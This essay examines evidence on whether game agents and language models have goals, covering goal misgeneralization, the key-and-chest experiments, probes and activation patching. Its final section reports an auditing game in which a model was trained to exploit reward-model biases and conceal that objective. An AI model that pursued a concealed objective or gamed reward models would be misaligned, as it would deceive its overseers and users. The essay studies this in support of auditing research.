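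The researchers knew that image networks often recognise objects by incidental features, so they looked for something that VPT might confuse with a tree. They chose a villager, a human-like character, in brown clothes. VPT sometimes attacked villagers who stood under leaves, but stopped after they ran away. The researchers then replaced a tree's trunk with a villager, left the leaves above him, and fenced him in with invisible blocks. In roughly 30% of episodes, VPT punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches.

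Jucys and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization but also say that VPT mistakes the villager for a tree, which is a different diagnosis. If VPT's goal is to get wood and it takes the villager for a tree trunk, it has the intended goal but misperceives the villager. It may perceive the villager accurately if its goal is to hit brown things under leaves. The same ambiguity occurs in Langosco and colleagues' introduction, which gives an agent that "might not recognize the coin" as an example of pursuing the wrong goal. Their formal definition permits this because it depends only on where the agent goes and how much reward it gets.

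Some evidence suggests that VPT mistook the villager for a tree. In one run, it attacked the villager and then opened its inventory, as it normally does after attacking a tree, and found it empty. An image of activity in the network's fifth convolutional layer also showed no clear boundary between the villager and the tree. The image is weak evidence, however, because the researchers had compressed the output of many filters into three colours, which could have hidden a boundary.

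VPT does not process the villager and a real tree in quite the same way. When both were in view, the pixels of the real tree had slightly more influence on its output. In a preliminary experiment, VPT could attack only when it gave that action a probability of at least 99%. It left the villager alone and still chopped a tree, though it later got stuck while trying to dig. So it gave a lower probability to attacking the villager than to attacking the tree. It may have partly detected that he was not a tree, or he may only have been a poor match for whatever it uses to recognise trees.

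### Telling a wrong perception from a wrong goal

An engineer could give the agent a closer look. An agent that wants wood and has misperceived a villager should stop when it gets a better view, or when its punches produce no logs. She could also look inside the network for a detector that responds differently to villagers and trees. If the agent registers the difference and attacks anyway, misperception is a poor explanation.

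| Observation | If the perception is wrong | If the goal is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the agent turns away after a closer look | expected | unexpected |
| the agent carries on after a closer look | possible, if it still cannot tell the difference | expected |
| a detector separates the objects, the agent uses it elsewhere, and it pursues both | unexpected | expected |
| nothing in the network separates the objects | possible | possible |

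The agent has to use the detector, so a probe that distinguished villagers from tree trunks would not be enough. The engineer would also want to show that changing the detector's activity affects VPT's behavior, such as how it moves around villagers in the open.

The last row of the table is the least helpful. If nothing in an agent distinguishes gems from lines, going to the gem sounds like a mistake, because the agent could not have avoided it. But then only the agent's training history or its designers' wishes could limit its goal to lines, since nothing inside it would.

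The existing evidence on VPT nearly provides the first test. VPT stopped pursuing villagers when they ran away, which counts against a goal of attacking villagers as such. But we would expect the same behavior if its goal were to hit brown things under leaves, because a running villager is soon out from under the leaves. The fence that kept the villager still also prevented VPT from getting closer to him. In one recorded episode, VPT punched him for about three seconds and then looked up to chop the logs above, which might be a correction or the next step in its routine for felling a tree. Jucys and colleagues add that a retrained VPT might behave differently towards the villager.

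The maze agents can't learn more by taking a closer look, because they see the whole maze at every step and have no memory. Their choices do give some evidence of a detector. Most of the first 100 agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line, and many preferred the green line to the yellow gem, so some probably did both. Such an agent can tell a gem from a line, at least when both appear in the channel it uses. If it strongly prefers the green line, it also often passes up a nearer gem, and an agent that wanted any object bright in that channel would have no reason to do that. When it chooses the yellow gem over the red line, it may be settling for the best match it can see.

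## Agents that collect keys: telling a means from an end

In the coin and maze games, the agent could go straight to the thing that brought the reward. In other games, it must first collect a key, which brings no reward itself but opens a chest or lock that the agent needs to open to earn a reward. An agent that has learned such a game may collect keys only because they open things, or it may collect them even when they open nothing.

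Suppose two agents each have a goal state about keys. In one, the state becomes active only when the network also registers a chest that the agent can't yet open, and it turns off once the agent has enough keys. In the other, seeing any key activates the state. Getting a key would satisfy either state, so both have the same reference. But different states switch them on and off, so they differ in role, as Oedipus's two desires about Jocasta did.

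One could object that the first agent wants a *useful* key, so the two goals also differ in what would satisfy them. I doubt this. Someone who wants a key in order to open a door gets what she wanted when she gets the key, even if somebody has changed the lock. Only her desire to open the door remains unsatisfied. Even if the objection is right, the two goals differ in reference only because they differ in role.

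Psychologists draw a similar distinction. *GOALIATH* reports that Heyes and Dickinson count behaviour as goal-directed if the agent shows that it knows how the behaviour leads to the outcome (the belief criterion) and that it wants the outcome (the desire criterion). *Hierarchical Action Control* gives a test for each criterion: a goal-directed action changes when its causal link to its consequences changes, and also when the value of those consequences changes.

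### The devaluation test

*Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams in which animals learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter then paired the food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until the animals became averse to the food. When returned to the lever, animals that had not trained far beyond learning the task pressed less. The lever delivered no food during this test, so the animals could not learn anything new from the results of pressing. This procedure is called *outcome devaluation*. *Place vs. Response Learning* reports that experimenters have also used it on rats running mazes, the closest animal parallel to the agents here.

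A related procedure, *contingency degradation*, leaves the food's value unchanged but breaks the link between pressing the lever and getting food. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a version in which the animal gets the food whether or not it presses, and it then presses less. For an agent that collects keys, devaluation would make the chests worthless, and degradation would let the agent open them without keys. Either change makes keys useless, so an agent that wants them only as a means should stop collecting them, provided it can tell that something has changed.

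If the agent carries on, the result is harder to interpret. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* states the usual conclusion, that the current value of the outcome does not drive the action. Psychologists then call the action a habit, but an agent that wanted keys for themselves would carry on too. A further test can help to separate these possibilities:

| Change to the game | Key wanted as a means | Key wanted for itself | Habit set off by familiar scenes |
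| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the agent can tell that keys are useless | stops collecting | continues | continues |
| the agent cannot tell that keys are useless | continues | continues | continues |
| reaching a key requires an unfamiliar route | finds the route | finds the route | probably fails |

A trained game agent can't take the test in quite the same form as an animal. The rat learns in a separate phase that the food makes it ill, and this affects what it does when it returns to the lever. The game agent's weights stay fixed after training and the reward is not part of its input, so setting the reward for chests to zero would not change its behavior, whatever role keys played in its network.

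*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes two ways to devalue an outcome for an AI agent. The experimenter can set the reward to zero in a separate phase, or tell a language-model agent that the outcome is now worthless. In both cases the agent then takes the test without feedback. For a game agent, the separate phase would have to be further training. The agent could start this phase with keys and open chests that give no reward, so that it never practises collecting keys. Collecting fewer keys afterwards would suggest that it had wanted them for the chests. The engineer would also have to check that the agent could still navigate a maze, because the extra training might have damaged its other skills.

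A negative result might only reflect how the agent stores what it has learned. Reinforcement learning distinguishes *model-based* control, which works out where an action will lead, from *model-free* control, which stores a value for the action itself. *Predictive representations* (2024) connects these two kinds of control with goal-directed and habitual behaviour. A model-free agent would keep collecting keys after the chests lost their value, because its stored value for collecting keys has not changed. The agent learned that value only because chests followed. Keys were therefore a means during training, but they no longer have that role in the agent's network.

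Schulz and Scheuber think behaviour alone rules out few explanations, because a network can solve such a simple task in many ways. They would therefore silence the pathway that links the cue directly to the response. If the agent then stopped working for worthless outcomes, an overly strong habit had probably kept it working. They acknowledge that this test requires a network in which an experimenter can tell the habitual parts from the goal-directed ones.

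### Twice as many keys as chests

In the keys-and-chests experiment, Langosco and colleagues adapted Heist, a maze game with keys and locks, so that an agent collects keys and uses up one for each chest it opens. In both training and testing, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

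A little arithmetic shows what this reversal does. Let *C* be the number of chests in a maze, *n* the number of keys the agent has picked up so far and *s* the number it has spent. Then *C* − *s* chests are still shut and the agent holds *n* − *s* keys, so the number of further keys it can use is

(*C* − *s*) − (*n* − *s*) = *C* − *n*

The training mazes contain only *C*/2 keys, so this number never falls below *C*/2, and every key in training was useful. The test mazes contain 2*C* keys, so once the agent has picked up *C* of them, the rest are useless.

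At test, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, shown in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode on this, leaving a chest unopened. Langosco and colleagues describe its behavioural objective as collecting as many keys as possible and sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that it learned this partly because keys appear more often than rewards and are therefore easier to learn from. They do not say how often the agent collected surplus keys.

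The surplus keys are limited evidence that the agent wants keys as an end. Collecting them delays the last reward, but the discount factor in these experiments was 0.999 per step, so a 20-step detour reduces the value of that reward by only about 2%. Training also never gave the agent a reason to track how many keys it needed. An agent that wanted keys only to open chests, but could not tell when it had enough, would behave in much the same way. It would have the intended goal but be wrong about the level, like the coin agent with an out-of-date estimate.

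The inventory pictures are stronger evidence against this explanation, because the agent gave up a chest to pursue pictures of keys it already held. It may have mistaken the pictures for keys in the maze, but an agent that wanted the chest would have had little reason to fetch more keys when it could open the chest with one it had. The agent seems to have been attracted more by how keys look than by what they can open.

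*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* describes a similar result in a game with apples, shields and monsters. A monster destroys the agent on contact unless the agent has a shield, in which case the monster is destroyed and the shield is used up. The agent trained on short runs with five monsters. On longer test runs, it kept collecting far more shields than it needed, even after all the monsters were gone. Again, it might have sought shields for their own sake, or as protection against monsters it had learned to expect in training.

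The person who proposed the keys-and-chests game in 2019 suggested writing two agents by hand, one to collect keys as efficiently as possible and one to open chests as efficiently as possible, and measuring which of them the trained agent resembles more closely. This comparison would make the claim about the agent's behavioural objective more precise, but it would not show whether the network has a state that treats keys as a means.

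### Blue key first

A master's thesis, which its author summarised in a 2026 online post, examined the internals of an agent trained on the original Heist game. Each maze has up to three locks, and the agent must collect the blue, green and red keys in that order to reach a gem. The network is related to the one in the cheese maze but smaller, with five convolutional layers instead of fifteen, and was trained for about 800 million steps.

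The author then put the four objects in the arms of a cross-shaped maze with no locks. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it went to the blue key first in about 93% of runs. This resembles a failed devaluation test, because blue keys are useless in this maze. The agent may want blue keys whatever they open, or it may follow a fixed order. It may also respond as if there were still a lock to open, because keys and locks came in pairs during training. A blue key on the screen was then a reliable sign of a blue lock, so the agent had no need to look for the lock itself.

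To see how the network registers its current target, the author trained linear probes on each of several layers. One set of probes predicted which object the agent was after, and another predicted the direction it would move:

| Accuracy by layer, from input to output | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current target | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
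| Direction | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

The author concludes that the network first identifies its target and then works out how to get there. The 99.3% calls for some caution, because the agent nearly always collects the objects in the same order, so its current target is nearly always the first in that order still in the maze. A probe could do very well by detecting which keys were left, even if the network had no separate state for the target.

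Another experiment compared the network's response to different objects in the same place. As the agent walked through a T-shaped maze, the author ran the network at each step on four versions of the screen, with a blue key, a green key, a red key or the gem at the end of one arm. Mostly the same channels were active for all four objects, but at different strengths. During a walk, the activity for the four objects rose and fell together, with average correlations of 0.956 in conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a. The cheese maze agent, by contrast, had channels dedicated to its one target.

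If the strength of the activity marks the target, changing the strength should change the target. Adding 4.8 to every activation in conv4a sent the agent to the green key first in 94% of runs, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52%. The best offset in conv4a selected the gem in only about 3% of runs, but an offset in the first layer selected it in 50%.

The author proposes that strongly negative activity marks the regions the agent still has to visit. This activity fades as the agent collects the objects. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end. Raising all the activations therefore makes the start of the game resemble a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. On this account, the offset works more like a false belief about how far the game has progressed than a new desire for green keys. The author does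 not know why lowering the activations leads to the red key.

A more direct test of this explanation was to set the activations to zero in chosen regions of the cross-shaped maze. In every test, the agent avoided those regions, although nothing blocked its way into them, and went to the remaining one, whichever object it contained. Zeroing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough. These channels therefore seem to mark places to visit, but a network could mark a place this way whether it treated the object there as a means or an end.

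Zero is within the normal range of these activations, so this result is more convincing than those from the offsets. The author warns that the offsets push the network into states it does not normally enter and may not work through the mechanism that usually selects the target. In a related experiment that set single channels at single squares, most of the successful values were beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activity. The study also covers only one game and one compressed architecture, and most of its results come from a single point in training. Different channels did particular jobs at different checkpoints, although the general pattern remained.

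Something in the Heist network thus determines which object the agent goes to next, and this choice depends on which keys remain. No experiment showed that this choice depends on the locks. The order of collection could be a plan for reaching the gem, or just a routine that happened to reach it in every training maze.

### Steps in a Sokoban plan

A network that plays Sokoban provides better evidence of means. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. It had learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning, and it is recurrent, meaning it carries internal activity over from one move to the next.

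The researchers found that many of the network's channels store future moves, and called these *path channels*. Each path channel for boxes corresponds to a direction. High activity at a square in the "right" channel means that when a box is at that square, the agent will push it right. The network builds a route by extending this activity forwards from the box and backwards from the target until the two parts meet. A wall or other obstacle produces negative activity, which spreads back along the route and erases the steps that led there. If two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

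This is close to what the devaluation test looks for, except that it happens inside the network. A push to the right is in the plan because it connects with later pushes that bring the box to a target. The push has the role of a means, since the network removes it if an obstacle makes the later pushes impossible.

To check that the network uses these channels, the researchers erased what each had stored from earlier moves and let the network recompute its activity from the previous screen alone. This disturbs the network less than setting the channels to zero outright:

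| Channels erased | Fall in the rate of solved puzzles |
| --- | --- |
| all 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| the 37 other channels | 10.5% |

They also edited the channels to change the action the agent was about to take. Editing the channels for box movements worked in 86.3% of cases. Editing those for the agent's own movements worked in 53.2%, probably because these channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box. Using directions found by earlier probes worked less often, in 82.5% and 20.7% of cases respectively. The researchers think this is because the probes also relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

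Some channels store a step that the agent will take later. When two boxes had to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stored the second push well before the agent made it, and the corresponding short-term channel became active only after the first push. The researchers analyzed one network in detail and found the same mechanisms in four others trained from different random seeds.

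The study also shows that an agent can have a consistent preference without a state that represents it. Each move reduced the agent's reward by 0.1 in training, and the agent usually takes the shorter of two routes. But the path channels do not represent a route's length. The network extends every route at a limited speed, so the shorter one tends to connect first, and the agent then takes it. The researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer route.

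The experiments give less evidence of what the agent's end is. Its plans lead to target squares, but *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* points out that the game makes it infeasible to give this agent a different target. This makes it hard to test whether the plans are about the target squares themselves or about some feature they share.

### Showing that a key is a step

For the Heist agent, an engineer would need to find that the key state depends in a similar way on something further along the route. She would probably have to train a new agent, with some mazes in which the keys open nothing. Otherwise training would not reward the network for distinguishing useful keys from useless ones, just as the default CoinRun training did not reward the agent for distinguishing the coin from the end of the level.

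She could then compare two mazes that differ only in whether a blue lock stands between the agent and the gem. If the agent fetches the blue key only when the lock is there, its behaviour is consistent with the key being a means. To test whether the network also works this way, she would copy the activity that represents the lock from the locked maze into a run on the open one. If the network does work this way, the key state should become active and the agent should go for the key. Suppressing the key state in the locked maze should stop the agent from fetching the key, while the network still represents the gem as its later target. She would not expect these results if the agent were following a routine of collecting blue, green and red keys in order.

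Even if the agent seeks the key only when there is a lock, this would not show that it seeks the key as a means to the gem. It might want to open locks for its own sake, and would then keep fetching keys for locks with nothing behind them. So the experimenter would also need mazes that still contain the lock but have the gem out in the open. If the agent ignores the key in these mazes because of internal activity that represents the gem's location, then the key state serves the goal of reaching the gem.

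## A language model told to reach a square on a grid

The game agents in the earlier sections acquired whatever goals they had through training. A language model, a network trained to predict text, can also get a goal from a prompt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to move across a grid to a marked square, then looked in its activations for information about the grid and the route.

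Nobody trained the model to reach that particular square, and the same model should go to a different square if the prompt marks one. Unlike the CoinRun agent's input, the prompt also includes the intended objective, which is to go from A to G, avoid the walls and take as few steps as possible. It is less certain what the model does with a target named in the prompt.

### From a letter to a square

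The model receives the grid as symbols, with numbered rows and columns. A hash sign is a wall, an underscore is an open square, A is the agent's position and G is the goal. The model reasons in writing and then outputs one of four moves, which a program carries out.

A state in this network is about the right square only if several links hold. The prompt's legend links the letter G to the word "goal". The model has to find that letter in the text and work out which square it marks. The program then has to count reaching that square as success. This last link is outside the model, so if the researchers secretly made the program end the run at another square, the model's activations on the first move would be the same.

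Some philosophers doubt that a text-only model's symbols can refer to anything, because the model never perceives what they stand for. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a causal chain links cats to the model's activations, since cats cause text about cats, which causes the activations. The chain is much shorter for the grid, where the program prints a G in a certain place because the goal is there.

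A separate dispute is about whether a model's words mean anything. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that literal meaning requires certain intentions that language models cannot plausibly have. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) shows how even novel text from a model might inherit its meaning from text that people wrote. Neither view settles whether the grid agent has a goal, because the program moves the agent left when the model outputs "LEFT", whether or not the word means anything.

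### Moves on the original and transformed grids

Arghal and colleagues generated ten random grids for each combination of five sizes, from 7×7 to 15×15, and six wall densities. The model attempted each grid ten times and could take up to 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest path. The researchers used a search algorithm to find the best moves from each square, then measured the share of the model's moves that were among them. That share was 100% on open grids and 66.6% on mazes with no loops. It fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest.

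The model could see the whole grid at every step. In earlier trials where part of the grid was hidden, it backtracked needlessly and walked towards dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, did the same. The researchers could not easily have distinguished these mistakes from a failure to pursue the goal.

An agent that had learned to go right would do badly on the mirror image of a level it did well on. To look for similar biases, the researchers reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, exchanged its rows and columns, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes affects the length of the shortest path. Across 300 pairs of grids, they found no significant change in the success rate or the share of optimal moves, with p-values between 0.18 and 0.95.

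This test may miss a bias toward one direction. If the goal in a random grid is as often to the left as to the right, an agent that is better at going right will gain on some reflected grids and lose on others, so the average difference will be close to zero. The size of the change on each grid, whether a gain or a loss, would help reveal the bias. The perfect score on open grids does rule out a simple habit of going right.

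### A key with no door

In three further variants, the researchers added a key, which the agent picks up by stepping on its square:

| Variant | Runs that reached the goal | Optimal moves | Runs that picked up the key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a locked door blocks the path | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| the door is gone | 98.9% | 97.2% | 17.0% |
| two equally short paths, key on one | 71.4% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
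| the same two paths, no key | 75.5% | 74.3% | not applicable |

The first two rows provide the comparison missing for the Heist agent. The language model always fetched the key when it needed one and usually left it alone when there was no door, as expected if it treated the key mostly as a means. But the key still attracted it somewhat. With the door gone, 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because about half of all possible moves bring an agent closer to any given square. It is also based on few moves. The 67.3% is easier to interpret, since an agent indifferent to the key should take that path about half the time, unless it preferred the path for some other reason.

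Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the goal in the prompt conflicts with associations from training, such as that between keys and progress in games. Another possible explanation is that the model applied the prompt's instructions about keys even though there was no door to open. The prompt describes the rules for keys and doors at length and stresses that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. Removing these rules but leaving the key on the grid would help separate the two explanations.

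### The decoded map

To find out what the model encodes about the grid, the researchers saved its activations at the markers between the prompt and the reasoning, and at those between the reasoning and the answer. A probe took these activations and the coordinates of one square and labeled the square as agent, goal, wall, open or outside the grid. Repeating this for every square produced a decoded map.

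A probe with one hidden layer labelled about 70% of squares correctly from the model's activations before it reasoned, and 75.7% on 11×11 grids. It found the goal square in 83–99% of cases and the agent's square in 72–100%, depending on grid size, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal or the agent. When the researchers kept only the most likely square for each, the guesses were exactly right less often on larger grids, but on average they were less than two steps from the true position, even on 15×15 grids. The probe was worse at finding walls.

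A linear probe reached only 39.1% on the 11×11 grids, and Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the grid non-linearly. The design of the probe could explain this result, however. For each label *c*, a linear probe that receives activations **h** and coordinates *x* and *y* computes

score_c = **w**_c · **h** + u_c *x* + v_c *y* + b_c

The contribution of **h** is the same for every square, so the activations don't affect how the probe ranks squares by how likely each is to be the goal rather than an open square. The probe could not locate the goal even if the activations encoded its coordinates in the simplest possible way.

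The researchers also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. They avoided predicting one move at a time because the decoder could then have continued a plausible route by itself. Their best decoder gave these results:

| Correct prediction of | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| the next five moves, in order | 7.3% | lower |

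Random guessing would get the next move right 25% of the time and all of the next five right 0.1% of the time. But routes rarely double back and often continue in a straight line, so a decoder that had learned only the usual shape of routes would also do better than random guessing. This makes the five-move result weaker evidence of a plan than the comparison with 0.1% suggests.

After the model reasons, its next move becomes easier to decode, but longer plans and the map become harder, with the accuracy of the decoded map dropping from 75% to 60%. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from the layout of the grid towards the choice of the next move. The model may also need the map less at that point, because it may already have written the move in its reasoning.

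### A wrong map or a different goal

Like the coin agent with an out-of-date estimate, the language model might make a non-optimal move because it is heading for the right target but is mistaken about where that target is. Suppose G is two squares to the agent's right, but the decoded map puts it two squares to the left. That error would explain a move to the left, which is optimal on the decoded map but not on the true grid. It would not explain a move upwards, which is non-optimal on both.

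Arghal and colleagues computed the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. They conclude that inaccurate representations, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial fraction of the failures.

Their published rates also allow an approximate division of all the moves:

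| The move was right on | 7×7 grids | 15×15 grids |
| --- | --- | --- |
| both maps | 89% | 66% |
| the true grid only | 8.5% | 13% |
| the decoded map only | 1.3% | 13% |
| neither | 1.4% | 8.5% |

If the decoded map accurately recorded the agent's beliefs, it should predict the agent's moves better than the true grid does. It predicts them much worse on small grids and about equally well on the largest. The agent evidently has information about the grid that the probe misses. Some moves may look right on the decoded map only because of errors in the decoding.

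The researchers attribute the shortfall to having picked a single square each for the agent and the goal from blurred decoded maps. When they allowed several candidate squares for each, the decoded maps explained more of the moves than the true grid did. However, adding candidates also makes any move more likely to count as right. Scoring random moves against the same candidates would be a useful control.

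An engineer could also apply the method to the key by computing the best route to it on the decoded map and checking whether that route predicts the model's moves better than the best route to G. She would need a new probe, because the existing one has no label for a key.

This method does not cover the possibility that a model has goal G and a correct belief about the grid but still chooses a wrong move. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B and two other models on 5×5 grids where the agent saw only the neighbouring squares and remembered those it had already seen. They trained a linear probe to recover the value of each move, defined by the remaining distance to the goal on the map known so far. In 37.5% of states, the probe ranked a best move first but GPT-OSS-20B chose a worse one. The reverse happened in 0.1%. On their interpretation, the model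 represents which move is better but does not reliably use this information. The resulting move would be wrong on both maps, so an engineer might mistake it for evidence of a different goal.

However, the probe was right in 99.7% of states, regardless of what the model did. It may have decoded information from which the values can be calculated, even if the model never compared the moves.

### Whether the decoded states cause the moves

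The evidence so far is correlational. Arghal and colleagues also tried activation patching on pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and had no optimal move in common. They patched the activations that the probes had read and those at the grid symbols. Patching a single layer did not change the model's move in any of 456 runs. Patching all layers at once changed the move, but only at the grid symbols or just before the answer. The move stayed the same in all 144 control runs, as it should have.

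Replacing every layer's activations at the grid symbols is close to giving the model a different grid, so the move should change even if the model does not build the decoded map. The experiments therefore do not show that the states the probes read cause the moves. They also do not rule this out, because the model can use the grid in the prompt again at any point in its reasoning to compensate for a patch elsewhere.

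Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found better causal evidence for this kind of rereading in a different model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B. Their prompts listed several programming tasks to complete in order. They identified a set of attention heads, components that bring information from earlier text to the current position, and changed what these heads read from the task list. When they altered 250 heads this way, the model wrote code for the next task on a different prompt's list about 94% of the time, even in another programming language. They conclude that the model repeatedly recovers its current goal from the prompt and compares it with the progress so far, rather than carrying the goal forward as one lasting state. Their evidence on how it tracks progress is weaker, since transferring the progress information produced the predicted task in only about 57%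 of cases.

If GPT-OSS-20B works similarly on the grid, the markers after the prompt may be a poor place to look for its goal state, because the probes could recover G's position there while the model got the position it acts on directly from the grid.

### Effort relative to ability

An agent can also fail because it lacks the necessary skills. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses the abilities it has. If *R* is the score on a task, a model's goal-directedness is

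GD = (E[R_model] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_able] − E[R_random])

Here R_random is the score from random choices, and R_able is the best score the model's abilities allow. A goal-directedness of 1 means the model uses those abilities fully. As an invented example, suppose random choices produce a 15 cm tower of blocks, and the model could build an 18 cm tower but builds a 17 cm one. Its goal-directedness is then 2/3.

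In one experiment, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after taking noisy measurements. Everitt and colleagues separately tested how accurately each model could measure a block, and used the errors to simulate how tall a tower it could have built. Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, built shorter towers than that. They all took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once.

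This measure corrects for ability and the decoded map is meant to correct for belief, but neither identifies a competing goal. Everitt and colleagues assess only the goal given in the prompt, and they note that training may also have taught models to keep their answers short or finish quickly. On the grid, an agent could score low because it wanted the key or because it was careless about finding G.

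### Whether a prompted goal is a desire

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that almost all the theories of belief and desire it surveys suggest that agents built on language models can have both. On some of these theories, a desire is a suitable set of dispositions across actual and possible circumstances. Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious because a small change in a prompt's wording can greatly change what a model does, which they consider perhaps the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs and desires. They also note that an agent's goals come from the user's instructions and that each session starts with no memory of earlier ones.

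The grid experiments address only part of this worry. Performance was fairly stable across different layouts, but the researchers did not systematically vary the wording of the instructions. Everitt and colleagues did add motivating and demotivating statements to one model's prompt, which modestly raised and lowered its performance. They did not test whether rephrasing the task would make a model pursue a different target.

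Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies to the problem of instability. A stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might produce the varied behaviour, or each session might produce a separate agent with its own desires. The second reply has an odd consequence for the grid. The prompt for each move contains the current grid but no record of earlier moves, so if every fresh prompt produces a new agent, a run of twenty moves involves twenty agents, each wanting to reach G.

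A less extravagant description is that one agent recovers the same goal twenty times. Sen Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that whether this counts as having a goal depends on the theory. It does not count if a goal has to be a single representation that the agent maintains until it succeeds. But on Fodor's view, as they describe it, the goal must be explicitly represented whenever it causes behaviour, which allows the agent to form the representation anew each time. The prompt would then help to fix the reference of the goal state at every move. If the researchers moved the letter G halfway through a run, the model's next goal state would be about the new square, and its input would contain no information about the old one.

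## A language model trained to have a hidden objective

The language model on the grid got its goal from the prompt, where anyone could read it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) instead trained an objective into a language model and challenged other researchers to find it, a setup they call an *auditing game*. The team that trains the model knows which objective it was trying to instil, so it can check the auditors' answers, which nobody could do for the CoinRun agent or the cheese agent.

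The objective concerns *reward models*. Developers usually train a language model to give answers that people like. People cannot rate millions of answers, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the ratings and use its scores as the reward. Reward models have biases of their own. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) found in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* that a leading open reward model often favours answers with redundant spacing or made-up content. A language model that aimed at high scores would exploit such biases even where users disliked the result. Marks and colleagues tried to produce a model with this aim.

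### Training on 52 supposed biases

The researchers first trained a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku to predict synthetic documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it makes no sense, and to answers that give a country's population in brackets. They also give lower scores to health advice that tells the user to see a doctor. This first stage exposed the model to these claims but did not reward it for acting on them. In later stages, the researchers trained it to act on most of the biases in conversation and not to reveal its objective.

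Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure with the same documents on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They sampled several answers to each of many user prompts. A language-model classifier then listed the biases each answer could have shown and the biases it did show, and the answer's score was the number of biases on both lists. The researchers used these scores for direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

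The score depended only on which listed behaviours an answer contained, so training would have favoured the same answers whether the model was trying to please reward models or had just picked up a few dozen odd habits. The training record fits both explanations, as it did with the coin and the right-hand end of the level.

The researchers could partly separate these hypotheses because they had held back five of the biases. They rewarded the model for showing 46 others and removed examples involving these five, which the model had only read about. (They separately treated the remaining bias, which concerns talk about the training process.) They then tested five of the trained biases and all five held-out ones, using 100 prompts for each in which the behaviour would be plainly out of place, such as adding chocolate to a traditional Caesar dressing. DPO made the model show both the trained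 and the held-out biases more often.

This is evidence that the model learned more than the habits it had practised. But the result depended on the training method. When the researchers trained the model to imitate the high-scoring answers, it showed the held-out biases less often than it had after reading the documents alone. They suspect their filter missed some examples where a held-out bias could have appeared but did not, and that imitating these examples taught the model to leave the bias out. DPO would largely avoid this, because both answers in a pair usually lacked the held-out bias.

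Even the DPO result does not show that the model aims at a score. The same documents describe all 52 biases, so the model may have learned to do whatever those documents describe.

### Four teams with different access

Four teams that did not know the objective investigated the original model. Three had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, and it failed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data. Four teams are too few to be sure of this, especially since the successful teams also had the weights and the teams may have differed in skill.

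Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a rerun of the game with AI agents as the auditors, which researchers can restart from scratch as often as they like. An agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of runs. Agents often got stuck on an early hypothesis, and pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were both key to finding the objective. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agents, so the rates may somewhat overstate their ability.

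### Training data, features and answers

The training data can reveal the objective almost directly. An auditor who notices chocolate in an odd recipe can search the data for chocolate and find a document describing how reward models supposedly rate it. The data are therefore evidence about the reference factor, at least if a model's history helps determine what its states are about. But they do not show that the model adopted the objective, since a student can learn what a teacher likes without caring about the teacher's approval.

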